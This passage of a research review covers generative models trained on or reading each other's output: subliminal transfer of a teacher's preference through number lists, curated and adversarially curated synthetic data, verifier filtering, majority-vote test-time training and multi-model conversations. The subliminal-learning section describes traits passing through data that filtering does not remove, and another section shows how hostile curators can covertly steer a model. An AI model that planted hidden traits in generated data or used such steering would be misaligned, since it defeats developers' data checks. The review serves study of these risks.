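Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small step of training. Let θ₀ be the settings of the shared base model, and let the teacher's settings be θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each setting. Suppose a developer trains the student to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. One small step then changes the student's settings by

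ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, take the inner product of the two:

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If d was a small training step towards liking cats, then to a first approximation the student's step will either increase the student's liking for cats or leave it unchanged.

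For example, suppose a model has two settings, a and b. Its output on number tasks is a + 0.1b, and b alone determines how much it favours cats. In the teacher, b is higher by 1, which raises the number output by 0.1. If a student has the same starting point, gradient descent would match that output by raising a by 0.099 and b by 0.0099, so the student would pick up about 1% of the teacher's preference. In a different base model, the output might be a − 0.1b. Training on the same numbers would lower b, and the student would favour cats slightly less.

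The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be too small to notice. It also covers only one small step from an identical starting point. In the experiment with numbers, the teacher has the same settings as the base model and differs only in its instructions, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the developer fine-tunes the student. Earlier experiments with openly available models used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition determines how many new parameters it has.

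In one test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher had a preference for wolves, which the student mentioned in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

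The student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. When the researchers removed this instruction for the test, the result at rank 32 fell from 50% to 13%. Adding the trained weights only where the name "Qwen" appeared recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

These results suggest that a small addition sometimes can't reproduce the teacher's numbers without also reproducing some of its preference, while full training can fit them another way. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not publish the details of that procedure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies.

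For synthetic consensus, subliminal learning would matter most when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model. Removing every mention of a subject from that output might then fail to stop the two models from sharing a preference about it. The effect is probably weak for text collected from the web, because that text comes from many models with different instructions, and pretraining changes all the weights. The experiments on animal preferences tested general preferences, such as a liking for cats, and do not show that lists of numbers could transmit a specific belief, such as the year a footbridge opened.

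### Tracking a specific false claim

The experiments measured quite different things, as the table shows.

| Work | Models | Distance between models | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Two or three language models | Similarity of completions, for one pair | Loss on real questions and answers |
| Wei and colleagues | Four image models | Variance of average image features | Distance from real images |
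| Wu and colleagues | Five image models | Not measured | Distance from real images |
| Gao and Li | One simulated text model and one simulated image model | Not measured | Distance of the average image from the original |
| Nief and colleagues | One teacher and one student | Whether the student adopts the teacher's preference | Does not apply to a preference |

None of these studies followed a specific false claim from one model to the others. The work on subliminal learning comes closest, since it traces one trait, but it covers a single transfer from teacher to student, and the trait is neither true nor false. The other studies use averages over many outputs, which one wrong year for the footbridge would barely change.

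The groups were also small. Experiments with five models can show that exchange has an effect, but they provide little evidence about a web with many sources of generated text, where one widely used model may supply much more than the rest. The language models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A larger model might memorise a claim from fewer pages, which would help a false year spread, but it might also retain a rare correct source that a smaller model would lose.

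For a direct test, researchers could invent a bridge and start with several language models that have no information about it. They would train one model to give a false opening year, let the models retrain on each other's output, and record the probability that each assigns to that year in every generation. In some runs, the training data would include a few human-written pages with the correct year. In others, the models would retrain without exchanging output, to show how often they arrive at the same year on their own. The researchers could then remove the model that introduced the error and see whether the others continued to pass it on.

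## What filtering, voting and human choice do to the loop

Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset of generated images, contains only the enlarged pictures, as Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Developers also use people or other programs to filter synthetic text before they train on it. Such selection can help keep a loop tied to reality if the person or program selecting has information that the model lacks. It can also entrench an error if people or programs tend to select outputs that contain it.

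### Keeping the preferred output

Ferbach and colleagues give each output x a rating r(x) and a weight w(x) = e^r(x), which is always positive. A user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to its weight. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is large, an output competes with a typical sample of the model's other outputs, so its new probability is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × w(x) / Eₜ[w]

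where Eₜ[w] is the average weight in generation t. The odds of one output against another are therefore multiplied by the ratio of their weights in every generation. The new average weight is

Eₜ₊₁[w] = Eₜ[w²] / Eₜ[w] = Eₜ[w] + Varₜ[w] / Eₜ[w]

The last term is positive as long as the outputs differ in weight, so the average keeps rising. Ferbach and colleagues proved that for any K of at least 2, the average rises to the highest weight among the first model's outputs, while the variance of the weights falls to zero. If several outputs share the top rating, they keep their original proportions to each other.

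Suppose 10% of a model's guides to a town say that the footbridge opened in 1912 and include a charming story about the mayor. The rest say 1932 and have no story. Users see four guides at a time and are twice as likely to pick a guide with the story as any one plain guide. The share of guides that say 1912 rises to 15% after one generation, 57% after five and 95% after ten. Curation favours the version users like better, however rare it is, whereas sharpening would have eliminated 1912 because it was rare. Two developers whose users have the same tastes would both end up with 1912, even if their models never exchanged data.

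The proof assumes unlimited samples and a model that can learn any distribution. Experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are consistent with it. In each round, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the rating was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed a plane, the model came to generate almost only planes. In another run, the rating was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it had chosen. This rating wasn't tied to a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the share of images in those classes grew.

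#### What real data changes

Real data limit the bias in the curated loop but do not remove it. If half of each training set is real and 10% of the real pages give 1912, the share of 1912 in the footbridge example settles at about 19% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth of each training set is real, the share settles at about 79%.

Ferbach and colleagues derived a general limit on how common any output can become when there is little synthetic data. Picking one of K outputs can multiply an output's share by at most K. Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data. It follows that if λ(K − 1) is below 1, no output can ever become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as it is in the real data. With four options and one synthetic page for every four real ones, the limit is four times its share of the real data. In their image experiment, a training set that was two-thirds real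 kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average rating rose a little and then levelled off.

The rating may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses users whose tastes shift in response to the model's output, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. For example, if readers came to expect a story in every town guide, the share of plain guides would fall even further.

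#### Users who select in bad faith

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) ask what happens if a competitor pays people to pick outputs that ordinary users dislike. Let f be the fraction of such hostile users and v(x) the weight they give to output x. With many options, the average weight for ordinary users changes in each generation by

(1 − f) × Var[w]/E[w] + f × Cov[w, v]/E[v]

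The first term is never negative. The covariance in the second term is positive if the two groups tend to like the same outputs, and then the model still moves towards what ordinary users want. If the covariance is negative enough, the model moves away from what they want.

A small group with strong preferences can keep a false claim in circulation. Suppose 80% of users are twice as likely to pick a page with 1932 as one with 1912, and the other 20% are ten times as likely to pick 1912. When each user chooses among many pages, the share of pages with 1912 settles at about 31%, even if it starts much lower.

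Wei and Zhang tested such attacks on CIFAR-10. Their simulated users liked planes most and cars second. When an attack reversed a carefully chosen 20% of the users' comparisons, the model ended up generating mostly images from the classes that users liked least. Reversing 20% at random did much less damage, although the results varied between runs. Image quality barely changed, so a check for blurred or broken pictures would not have revealed the attack.

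Adding real images moved the classes back towards their real proportions, but not towards the users' favourites. Wei and Zhang therefore consider real data an inadequate defence. This is less of a problem for a factual claim, because the developer wants the model to match the evidence and has no reason to prefer the more popular year.

#### More curation, worse ratings

When two models learn from each other, curating one more heavily can make it worse by its own users' standards. Suppose users of a text model prefer captions that are accurate and vivid, and extra curation raises both qualities by one point. An image model learns from these captions and produces exaggerated images for the vivid ones. The text model then learns from those images and loses 1.5 points of accuracy for every point of vividness that curation added. Its accuracy ends up half a point lower than before, even though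 every user picked the more accurate caption.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* proves that such reversals are possible and gives conditions that rule them out. Roughly, curation must push closely enough in the direction users want, and the exchange between models must not distort that push too much. The paper's numerical example also ends with a loss of half a point, but repeated retraining would not settle there, because one kind of disturbance grows by a factor of 1.64 on each pass through the loop. The simulations are better evidence. In one pair of simple models that did settle, extra curation of the first model raised its own rating but lowered the second's when the two were strongly linked.

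The paper also reports an experiment with two image models, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Half of each training set was real and half was curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's training set each round. This raised the model's rating when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, and lowered the rating when considerably more did. The extra images also reduced the real share of the training set from 50% to 40%, so curation was not the only thing that changed.

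### Checking output before reuse

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of the correct examples and a fraction b of the wrong ones. If a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b. With a = 90% and b = 45%, a model that is right 40% of the time improves to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds. A verifier that had learned the wrong year, 1912, from the copied pages might accept it twice as often as the right one, which would halve the odds of a correct answer each round.

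Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single round for classifiers that choose between two labels. Among the accepted examples, correct labels outnumber wrong ones if the generator's error rate is below

a/(a + b)

With unlimited data, the classifier learns whichever kind is the majority, so its accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at this threshold. For a = 90% and b = 45%, the threshold is an error rate of 67%. A quite unreliable verifier can therefore still be useful if it accepts correct answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

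#### A good model can be a poor judge

Feng and colleagues trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth in 20% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close in 60% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was right in only 19%. The network could often produce a correct answer, but its own probabilities did not reliably identify which one was correct.

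A new network trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original network. When an exact check removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network still beat the original when the check kept all the correct answers but let through about half of the wrong ones.

News summaries can't be checked exactly. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of selecting summaries written by Llama 2. Selection by overlap with human-written summaries worked best. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as picking at random. Llama 2 did better than Llama 3 when it selected its own most probable summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that these were easy to learn from, and that the new articles also added information. But choosing a model's most probable output is a form of sharpening, so the benefit of one round may not last over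 many rounds.

#### Convergence to the verifier's centre

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines many rounds of filtering. The verifier has a range of possible values centred on c and accepts examples that are roughly consistent with that range. If a model's estimate is above c, the verifier rejects more of its high outputs than its low ones. The accepted outputs then average closer to c, and the next model learns this average.

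For linear regression, they proved that the expected squared distance from c shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling error. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the model converges to c. A stricter verifier speeds this up without changing the end point. The model can move away from the truth even when the truth lies within the verifier's range, as the theorem assumes.

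Suppose a model's estimate for the footbridge is 1940, the verifier's centre is 1930, and each round removes a fifth of the distance between them. The estimate falls to 1938, 1936.4 and 1935.1, and after seven rounds it is almost 1932, the correct year. Further rounds move it towards 1930. A developer who stopped after seven rounds would conclude that verification had worked. A model that started at 1933 would also end near 1930, less accurate than when it started.

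Models filtered by the same verifier would all converge on 1930, even without reading each other's output. Their agreement would reflect the verifier's judgments, including its mistakes, so it would not independently confirm the year.

Yi and colleagues also tested image models trained on only 500 handwritten digits. A verifier trained on 60,000 digits rated the generated images for realism, and the researchers kept the top tenth. After 40 rounds, the error score had fallen to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 digits. Much of the improvement came from real images that only the verifier had seen. Verifiers trained on fewer digits produced smaller gains, and the weakest made the models worse.

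*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance first improves and then declines when developers use the same amount of filtered data in every round. Increasing the amount each round mostly avoided the decline.

### Training on the majority answer

A developer without a verifier can use agreement as a substitute. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without the correct answers:

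1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program finds the most common answer.
3. Each response that gives this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded responses more probable, and the process repeats.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

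| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | Not reported |

On MATH-500, the gains were close to those from training on the correct answers. Training on one set of problems also improved results on the other sets. In one case, the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes by over 20 percentage points.

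#### Five voters

A simple example shows how voting can help or harm. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five voters each have a probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time. If new voters learn the winning answers and vote in turn, their chance of being right falls to 19% after the second vote and 5% after the third. If p is 60%, the chance rises to 68%, 81% and 95% over the same three votes. Voting changes nothing when p is exactly 50%, but when p is close to 50%, each round nearly doubles its distance from 50%.

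The example assumes that voters are independent and equally accurate, and that each new voter learns the result of a separate vote. If the same five voters all learned the result of one vote, they would all give that answer in every later vote. With p = 40%, that answer would have a 32% chance of being right.

The two-answer assumption also matters, because with more possible answers the right one can win without a majority if the errors are scattered. If voters are right 40% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins about 60% of the time, with ties decided at random. Slips in a long calculation often scatter this way, while a copied claim such as 1912 concentrates errors on one answer. Concentrated errors may also explain the small gains on GPQA, since multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers.

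Correlated errors weaken the benefit of voting. Suppose that half the time all five voters rely on the same source and give the same answer, and the rest of the time they are independent. A vote then raises 60% accuracy only to 64%. More voters would help, but accuracy could never exceed 80%, because half the time they would all be repeating one source. How often real models make the same errors has to be measured.

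Questions also differ in difficulty. If voters are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, their average accuracy is 60%, but repeated voting makes them almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

| Accuracy at the start | After one vote | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every question | 32% | 19% | 5% |
| 60% on every question | 68% | 81% | 95% |
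| 60%, with a shared source half the time | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 63% | 59% | 52% |

In the last row, accuracy first rises, then falls below its starting value, while the voters agree more and more on every question. A developer who saw only the votes would think the model was steadily improving.

#### Reported failures

Zuo and colleagues noticed that their method worked even on hard problems where the majority was usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the correct answers would have given. They attribute this to the variety of wrong answers. If three of 20 responses give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer and 16 give other wrong answers, the 16 correctly receive no reward.

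This explanation is incomplete. In such a case, only the three wrong responses earn a reward, so training on that problem would make the wrong answer more common. The overall gains must therefore come from elsewhere, such as problems where the majority was right. Responses also became much shorter, falling in one test from about 2,300 tokens to 600 on the easiest problems, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit.

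The method improved accuracy less on harder problems. For a smaller Qwen model, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and by 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of prior knowledge. Some runs also failed because of an unsuitable temperature or batch size.

Later work describes directly how wrong answers become entrenched. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a case in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote each round. Checking answers with an outside tool can correct this, since the tool's result doesn't depend on how many responses agree. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that majority voting discards the information in less common answers, even when one of them is right. According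 to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other researchers have also documented failures and collapse.

The method works on fewer kinds of task than ordinary training, because a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that the method suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions but could not be used on the paper's programming tests. It could be used on a question about the year of a footbridge, and if most of the model's responses gave 1912, training would reinforce that year.

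### Choosing the cheaper source

People also decide how much real data there will be by choosing whether to consult an archive or ask a model. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this choice. Each person in a community can pay full price for a sample from the true distribution of knowledge, or a lower price for an AI-generated sample. The AI samples come from the same distribution with its tails cut off, so they never include rare knowledge. Everyone's samples together form the public's picture of the world.

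In Peterson's model, people value a sample by how much it improves public beliefs, and they learn from experience which source is worth its price. As rare knowledge disappears from public beliefs, finding it becomes more valuable, so some people have a reason to return to the fuller source. Whether enough of them do depends on the price difference and how quickly they notice what is missing. With the default settings, a 20% discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were with no discount.

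The figure comes from a simulation and would change under different assumptions. "Truth" in the simulation means a whole distribution, so the error is mainly a loss of breadth. The public could lose rare knowledge without coming to believe anything false.

A false claim can benefit from the same choice. In the footbridge example with the mayor's story, the share of 1912 settled at 19% when half of each training set was real and at 79% when only a tenth was. If asking a model becomes so easy that few people consult other sources, the share moves from 19% towards 79%, even though the real pages are just as accurate and users' tastes are the same. Each person who skips the archive saves an afternoon, but this mostly harms later readers.

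## Experiments in which unchanged models read each other's output

The loops described so far run through training, but text can also influence a model as soon as the model reads it. Experiments on this effect need no training runs, which makes them cheap enough for models to exchange thousands of messages and lets researchers include commercial models whose settings are secret.

### How earlier answers change later ones

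A model's answers become part of the text it uses to predict the next token, so an early answer can change later ones while the model's settings, θ, stay fixed. The network's attention components determine how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction. Ott describes induction heads, attention components that copy patterns from earlier in the text. Once "opened in 1912" has appeared, such a head makes 1912 more probable the next time the text reaches "opened in". Ott calls it "context collapse" when a model's context deteriorates during long generation, especially in many-step reasoning.

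This feedback can produce agreement. Suppose a model knows nothing about the footbridge and starts with odds of 1 to 1 between 1912 and 1932. Each time a date appears, its side of the odds goes up by one. If the first answer is 1912, the odds become 2 to 1, and the next answer is 1912 with probability 67%. A second 1912 raises this to 75%.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of 1912 answers eventually settles, but the early answers determine where, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. On average, two late answers from the same conversation match two-thirds of the time, while answers from separate conversations match half the time. If three such models take part in one conversation, they settle on the same share.

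At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the odds. After one answer of 1912, the next has an 80% chance of being 1912, and after two the chance is 90%. At this temperature, one year always takes over completely. After one answer of 1912, there is a 54% chance that 1932 never appears.

### Long conversations without a task

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk freely for 1,000 rounds. The researchers told each copy that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action it wanted. The copies spoke in random order and could respond to each other. A separate model selected who received each message but added nothing to the conversation. Each copy's input contained the recent messages and some older ones that a search program retrieved from that copy's records.

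The researchers ran three conversations with each of five models. Two were leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the others were Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini. They turned the text of every ten rounds into an embedding and measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is one minus their cosine similarity. To check this measure, they had two other models rate how similar in meaning the passages in 200 pairs were, without seeing the distances. Both models rated passages as less similar when the distance was larger.

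The conversations moved away from their starting point at first, but then the distance levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19. Separate conversations between copies of the same model also stayed fairly close to each other.

A conversation's distance from its start can level off even if the conversation hasn't narrowed. A conversation that jumped to an unrelated topic every ten rounds would also stay at a steady distance, although a larger one. Kong and colleagues therefore used two further measures. The first was the Vendi score, which estimates how many different meanings a sample effectively contains. In samples of ten short passages, it fell only slightly, from 7.2 in the first third of the conversations to 7.0 in the last third. The second measure showed a larger drop. It used a statistical topic model, which groups words that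 tend to occur together, and the effective number of topics in ten rounds fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

New words appeared throughout, so counting them would not have revealed the narrowing. In the last 200 rounds, the models introduced new words about twice as fast as random draws from the same word frequencies would.

#### Comparison with people on Reddit

Kong and colleagues also had three copies of a model discuss each of six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They did this with four models and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of the human replies. The table gives average scores, and higher scores mean more variety. The Vendi scores are fractions of the highest possible score.

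| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first passage | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Vendi score | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Change in Vendi score from early to late | +0.03 | −0.02 |

The Reddit discussions had more participants than the model discussions, which each had three copies of a model. Adjusting for this reduced the gap in Vendi score from 0.31 to 0.23 and barely changed the gap in distance.

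Most of the difference between people and models seems to exist before feedback could have much effect. The gap in Vendi score is many times larger than the change during the discussions. A second comparison, between 2,000 Reddit threads and the models' conversations without a task, also suggests this. The second message was already much further from the first on Reddit (0.69) than in the models' conversations (0.28). By message 92, the gap had shrunk, with distances of 0.75 and 0.46. Differences in message length account for only part of the gap.

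This is probably because copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tendencies, while Reddit users do not. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the models' conversations are narrower than human ones, but weak evidence that the narrowness comes from the models talking to each other.

#### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied. Some changed how the program generated text, by adjusting the temperature or maximum message length, or by penalising similarity to recent messages. Others removed the long-term memory, changed which memories the program retrieved, or rewrote the instructions, for example by giving each copy a personality. The researchers also varied the number of copies, combined different models, used models with fewer safety restrictions, ran the conversation with other software, and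 inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds. The remaining two methods changed the model itself, one by reducing its tendency to agree and the other by training it to produce varied text.

None of these changes reliably made the conversation broader while keeping it coherent. The unrelated passages shifted the discussion only briefly. Assigning the copies roles in a structured brainstorming session reduced variety in several models, even though one role was to maintain different lines of thought.

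Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 had opposite effects on words and meaning.

| Model | Increase in vocabulary | Distance from the start | Distance between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 36-fold | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 21-fold | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

At a temperature of 2, the models often produced fragments in several languages mixed with pieces of computer code. Such random mixtures probably have similar average embeddings, which would explain the small distances. Conversations generally moved furthest from their starting point at intermediate temperatures, which allowed variation without making the text incoherent.

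Training for variety also ended in nonsense, but this time the distance between conversations rose because each training run had led the model to repeat a different set of meaningless words. The same problem arose when Wei and colleagues measured image models, where a deteriorating model could appear to add diversity. Nonsense can raise or lower the distance between outputs, depending on its kind, so researchers also have to check whether the output is still usable.

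Kong and colleagues tested whether the conversations narrow because the models simply go along with each other. They identified a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal activity associated with agreeing, then pushed the activity the other way as the model generated text. On a separate test, this reduced the model's preference for agreeable answers by 58%. The model even began its answer with "No" when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations were as narrow as before.

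Some of the failures are less conclusive than others. Most conditions had only three runs of 200 rounds per model, so the tests could detect only large and consistent effects. AutoGen, another program for running conversations, increased Phi-4's distance from its starting point by 0.20 on average. This is about as far as the typical 1,000-round conversation moved in total, but the runs varied too much for the result to be statistically reliable. More runs might show that some of the 13 methods work for some models.

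The condition most relevant to a population of models from competing developers combined GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in a single conversation. These mixed groups moved no further from their starting point than groups of identical copies did, and their separate conversations were somewhat more alike than those of the copies. At least for these three models, mixing models therefore did not add variety.

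#### One model alone

A model talking to itself followed much the same pattern, moving early and then levelling off. For each of the four models that Kong and colleagues tested, its distance from the starting point did not differ reliably from that of a group of three. The narrowing therefore doesn't depend on exchange between models.

Conversation may even have increased the variety between runs. Separate conversations among three copies of Phi-4 were less alike than separate monologues by Phi-4. The same was true of GPT-5.6 Luna, but the difference was not reliable for GPT-4-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

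Kong and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network by passing transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examining its induction heads. They studied cases where a token had appeared several times, usually with the same continuation but sometimes with another. The four strongest heads gave 21% of their attention to places with the usual continuation and 13% to comparable places with a different one. The model also assigned the usual continuation a higher probability, by an average factor of about 50, and made it the top prediction in 61% of cases.

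This fits the idea that the models keep copying whatever has become common in the conversation. However, Kong and colleagues only observed the heads, and they call the copying a candidate mechanism. To show that the heads cause the narrowing, they would need to disable the heads and see whether later conversations became broader.

They also found that after 200 rounds, 92% of the words that were common in the early rounds were still in use, but only 17% of the rare ones were. Some of this gap would appear in any long text, because rare words are less likely to recur. If developers collected such conversations as training data, though, the text would already have lost some of its rare content, and retraining could add to the loss.

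### A narrow topic and an agreed claim

All these measures track the subject of a conversation, not what the models assert about it. "The footbridge opened in 1912" and "The footbridge opened in 1932" would probably have very similar embeddings. Models that argued over the year and never agreed would score as having a narrow conversation. The score would be broad if they discussed fifty bridges, even if they all agreed on a wrong opening date for each one.

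The content of the conversations makes it even harder to find a shared claim. Phi-4's conversations were mostly about clarifying tasks and giving feedback, and such advice is often too vague to be true or false. The four models in one analysis also shifted from statements towards questions, which leaves fewer claims to agree on.

Differences between the models also remained. GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards language associated with individualism, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards language associated with collectivism. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five models had written a passage, and it still worked throughout the 1,000-round conversations. The average probability it assigned to the correct model was 99% for passages by Claude Sonnet 5, 97% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 72% for GPT-4-mini, compared with 20% for guessing.

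The differences among these models show that a model can become narrower without becoming more like other models, which can also happen in separate lines of retrained models. They do not show how models would behave after reading each other's output, because each model had talked only to copies of itself.

### A shared pool of posts about Bitcoin

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, measured the distance between different models directly. They built a small imitation of the web from 20 human posts about cryptocurrency (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). Three models then repeatedly answered the same request for one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. The models were small versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, from companies in three countries.

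Each step worked as follows:

1. Each model received a random half of the posts in the pool.
2. It wrote 40 separate answers based on them.
3. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings and averaged them for each model.
4. They added one answer from each model to the pool.

After 60 steps, the pool held 200 posts, 90% of them synthetic. The researchers combined the distances between the models' average answers into one number, which fell from over 20 to about 5. Because this number counts every pair twice and adds up squares, its fall corresponds to a drop from roughly 8 to 2 in the typical distance between two models. Each model's 40 answers also became much more alike.

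The models moved from specific claims to the same cautious summary. At the first step, Llama predicted a stable price of around $30,000, DeepSeek named PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla as companies adopting cryptocurrency, and Mistral mentioned new digital currencies. At the last step, all three mentioned mainstream adoption, institutions, a growing user base, regulation, volatility and security.

#### Reading half of a growing pool

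The fall in distance has at least two possible causes. The models may have copied each other's posts. The samples they read also grew at every step, from 10 posts each at the start to 100 at the end, and larger samples from the same pool resemble each other more closely.

Suppose people had written all the posts, and 35% were positive throughout, as in the original 20. A random half of 20 posts contains 35% positive posts on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. For a random half of 200 posts, the standard deviation is 3.4 points. The shares of positive posts that two models read would typically differ by about 15 points at the start and 5 at the end.

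The same calculation works for any numerical feature of the posts. If the posts vary as much at the end as at the start, the typical difference between the averages of two random halves is proportional to

√(2/N)

where N is the number of posts in the pool. As N rises from 20 to 200, this difference shrinks by a factor of 3.2. The distance between the models shrank by a factor of about 4. The two factors are not directly comparable, because part of the original distance came from lasting differences between the models and not from what they had read. Still, larger samples could account for a substantial part of the fall without any synthetic text.

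Wang and colleagues report no control experiment that would separate the two causes. Such an experiment could add three new human posts at each step instead of the models' answers, while each model still read half the pool. If the distance still fell to about 5, the fall could be explained without synthetic text. Another experiment could keep the synthetic posts but have each model read only ten posts at every step.

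The paper's theoretical argument has the same gap. It replaces the language models with simpler ones that combine the same few bell curves in different proportions. After reading points from the pool, every model moves its proportions towards the pool's average. Each step shrinks the difference between two models' proportions to about 37% of its previous size, on average. The proof assumes that the models produced every point in the pool, but the difference shrinks because the models read from the same pool. Points from humans would bring the models together in the same way, provided each point clearly belonged to one of the curves.

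The final answers are the best evidence that the models also copied each other. Models that had only read the same human posts might well have agreed on the main themes, but it would be surprising if they had all written such similar sentences. This judgment rests on a few published examples, however, and doesn't show how much of the fall in distance came from copying.

The experiment also does not measure whether the answers are correct, because the question asks for a prediction. Wang and colleagues consider the convergence neither good nor bad in itself. The last answers make no claim about a price, so they are less informative than the first, though arguably safer. If the question had a known answer that only some of the original posts got right, the experiment would have shown whether the models were converging on evidence or on each other's mistakes.

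### Agreement on an arbitrary name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether a group of models can agree on a question that has no correct answer without anyone organising the agreement. It adapted the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people form conventions.

In the main version, 24 copies of a model play in random pairs. Each copy chooses one of ten letters as a name. If the two choices match, both players gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each copy's input describes its last five games, including both players' choices, but does not mention the wider group. The letters are listed in a new random order each time, so a preference for the first item can't produce agreement.

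The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the groups settled on a single letter, and all except those using Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 copies and groups that could choose from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

The copies reached agreement because they usually kept a letter that had matched their partner's and switched after a mismatch. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 that had matched its partner in the first game chose the same letter again 99% of the time. If the choices had differed, it switched to the other letter 97% of the time. Players using the slightly more common letter match more often, so they tend to keep using it.

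This is a clear case of agreement that began in model output and had no outside support. It differs from agreement on the wrong year for a footbridge's opening, which stays wrong however many models repeat it. The players had a reason to agree, and the letter became the correct prediction once everyone used it.

#### A bias that a single question does not reveal

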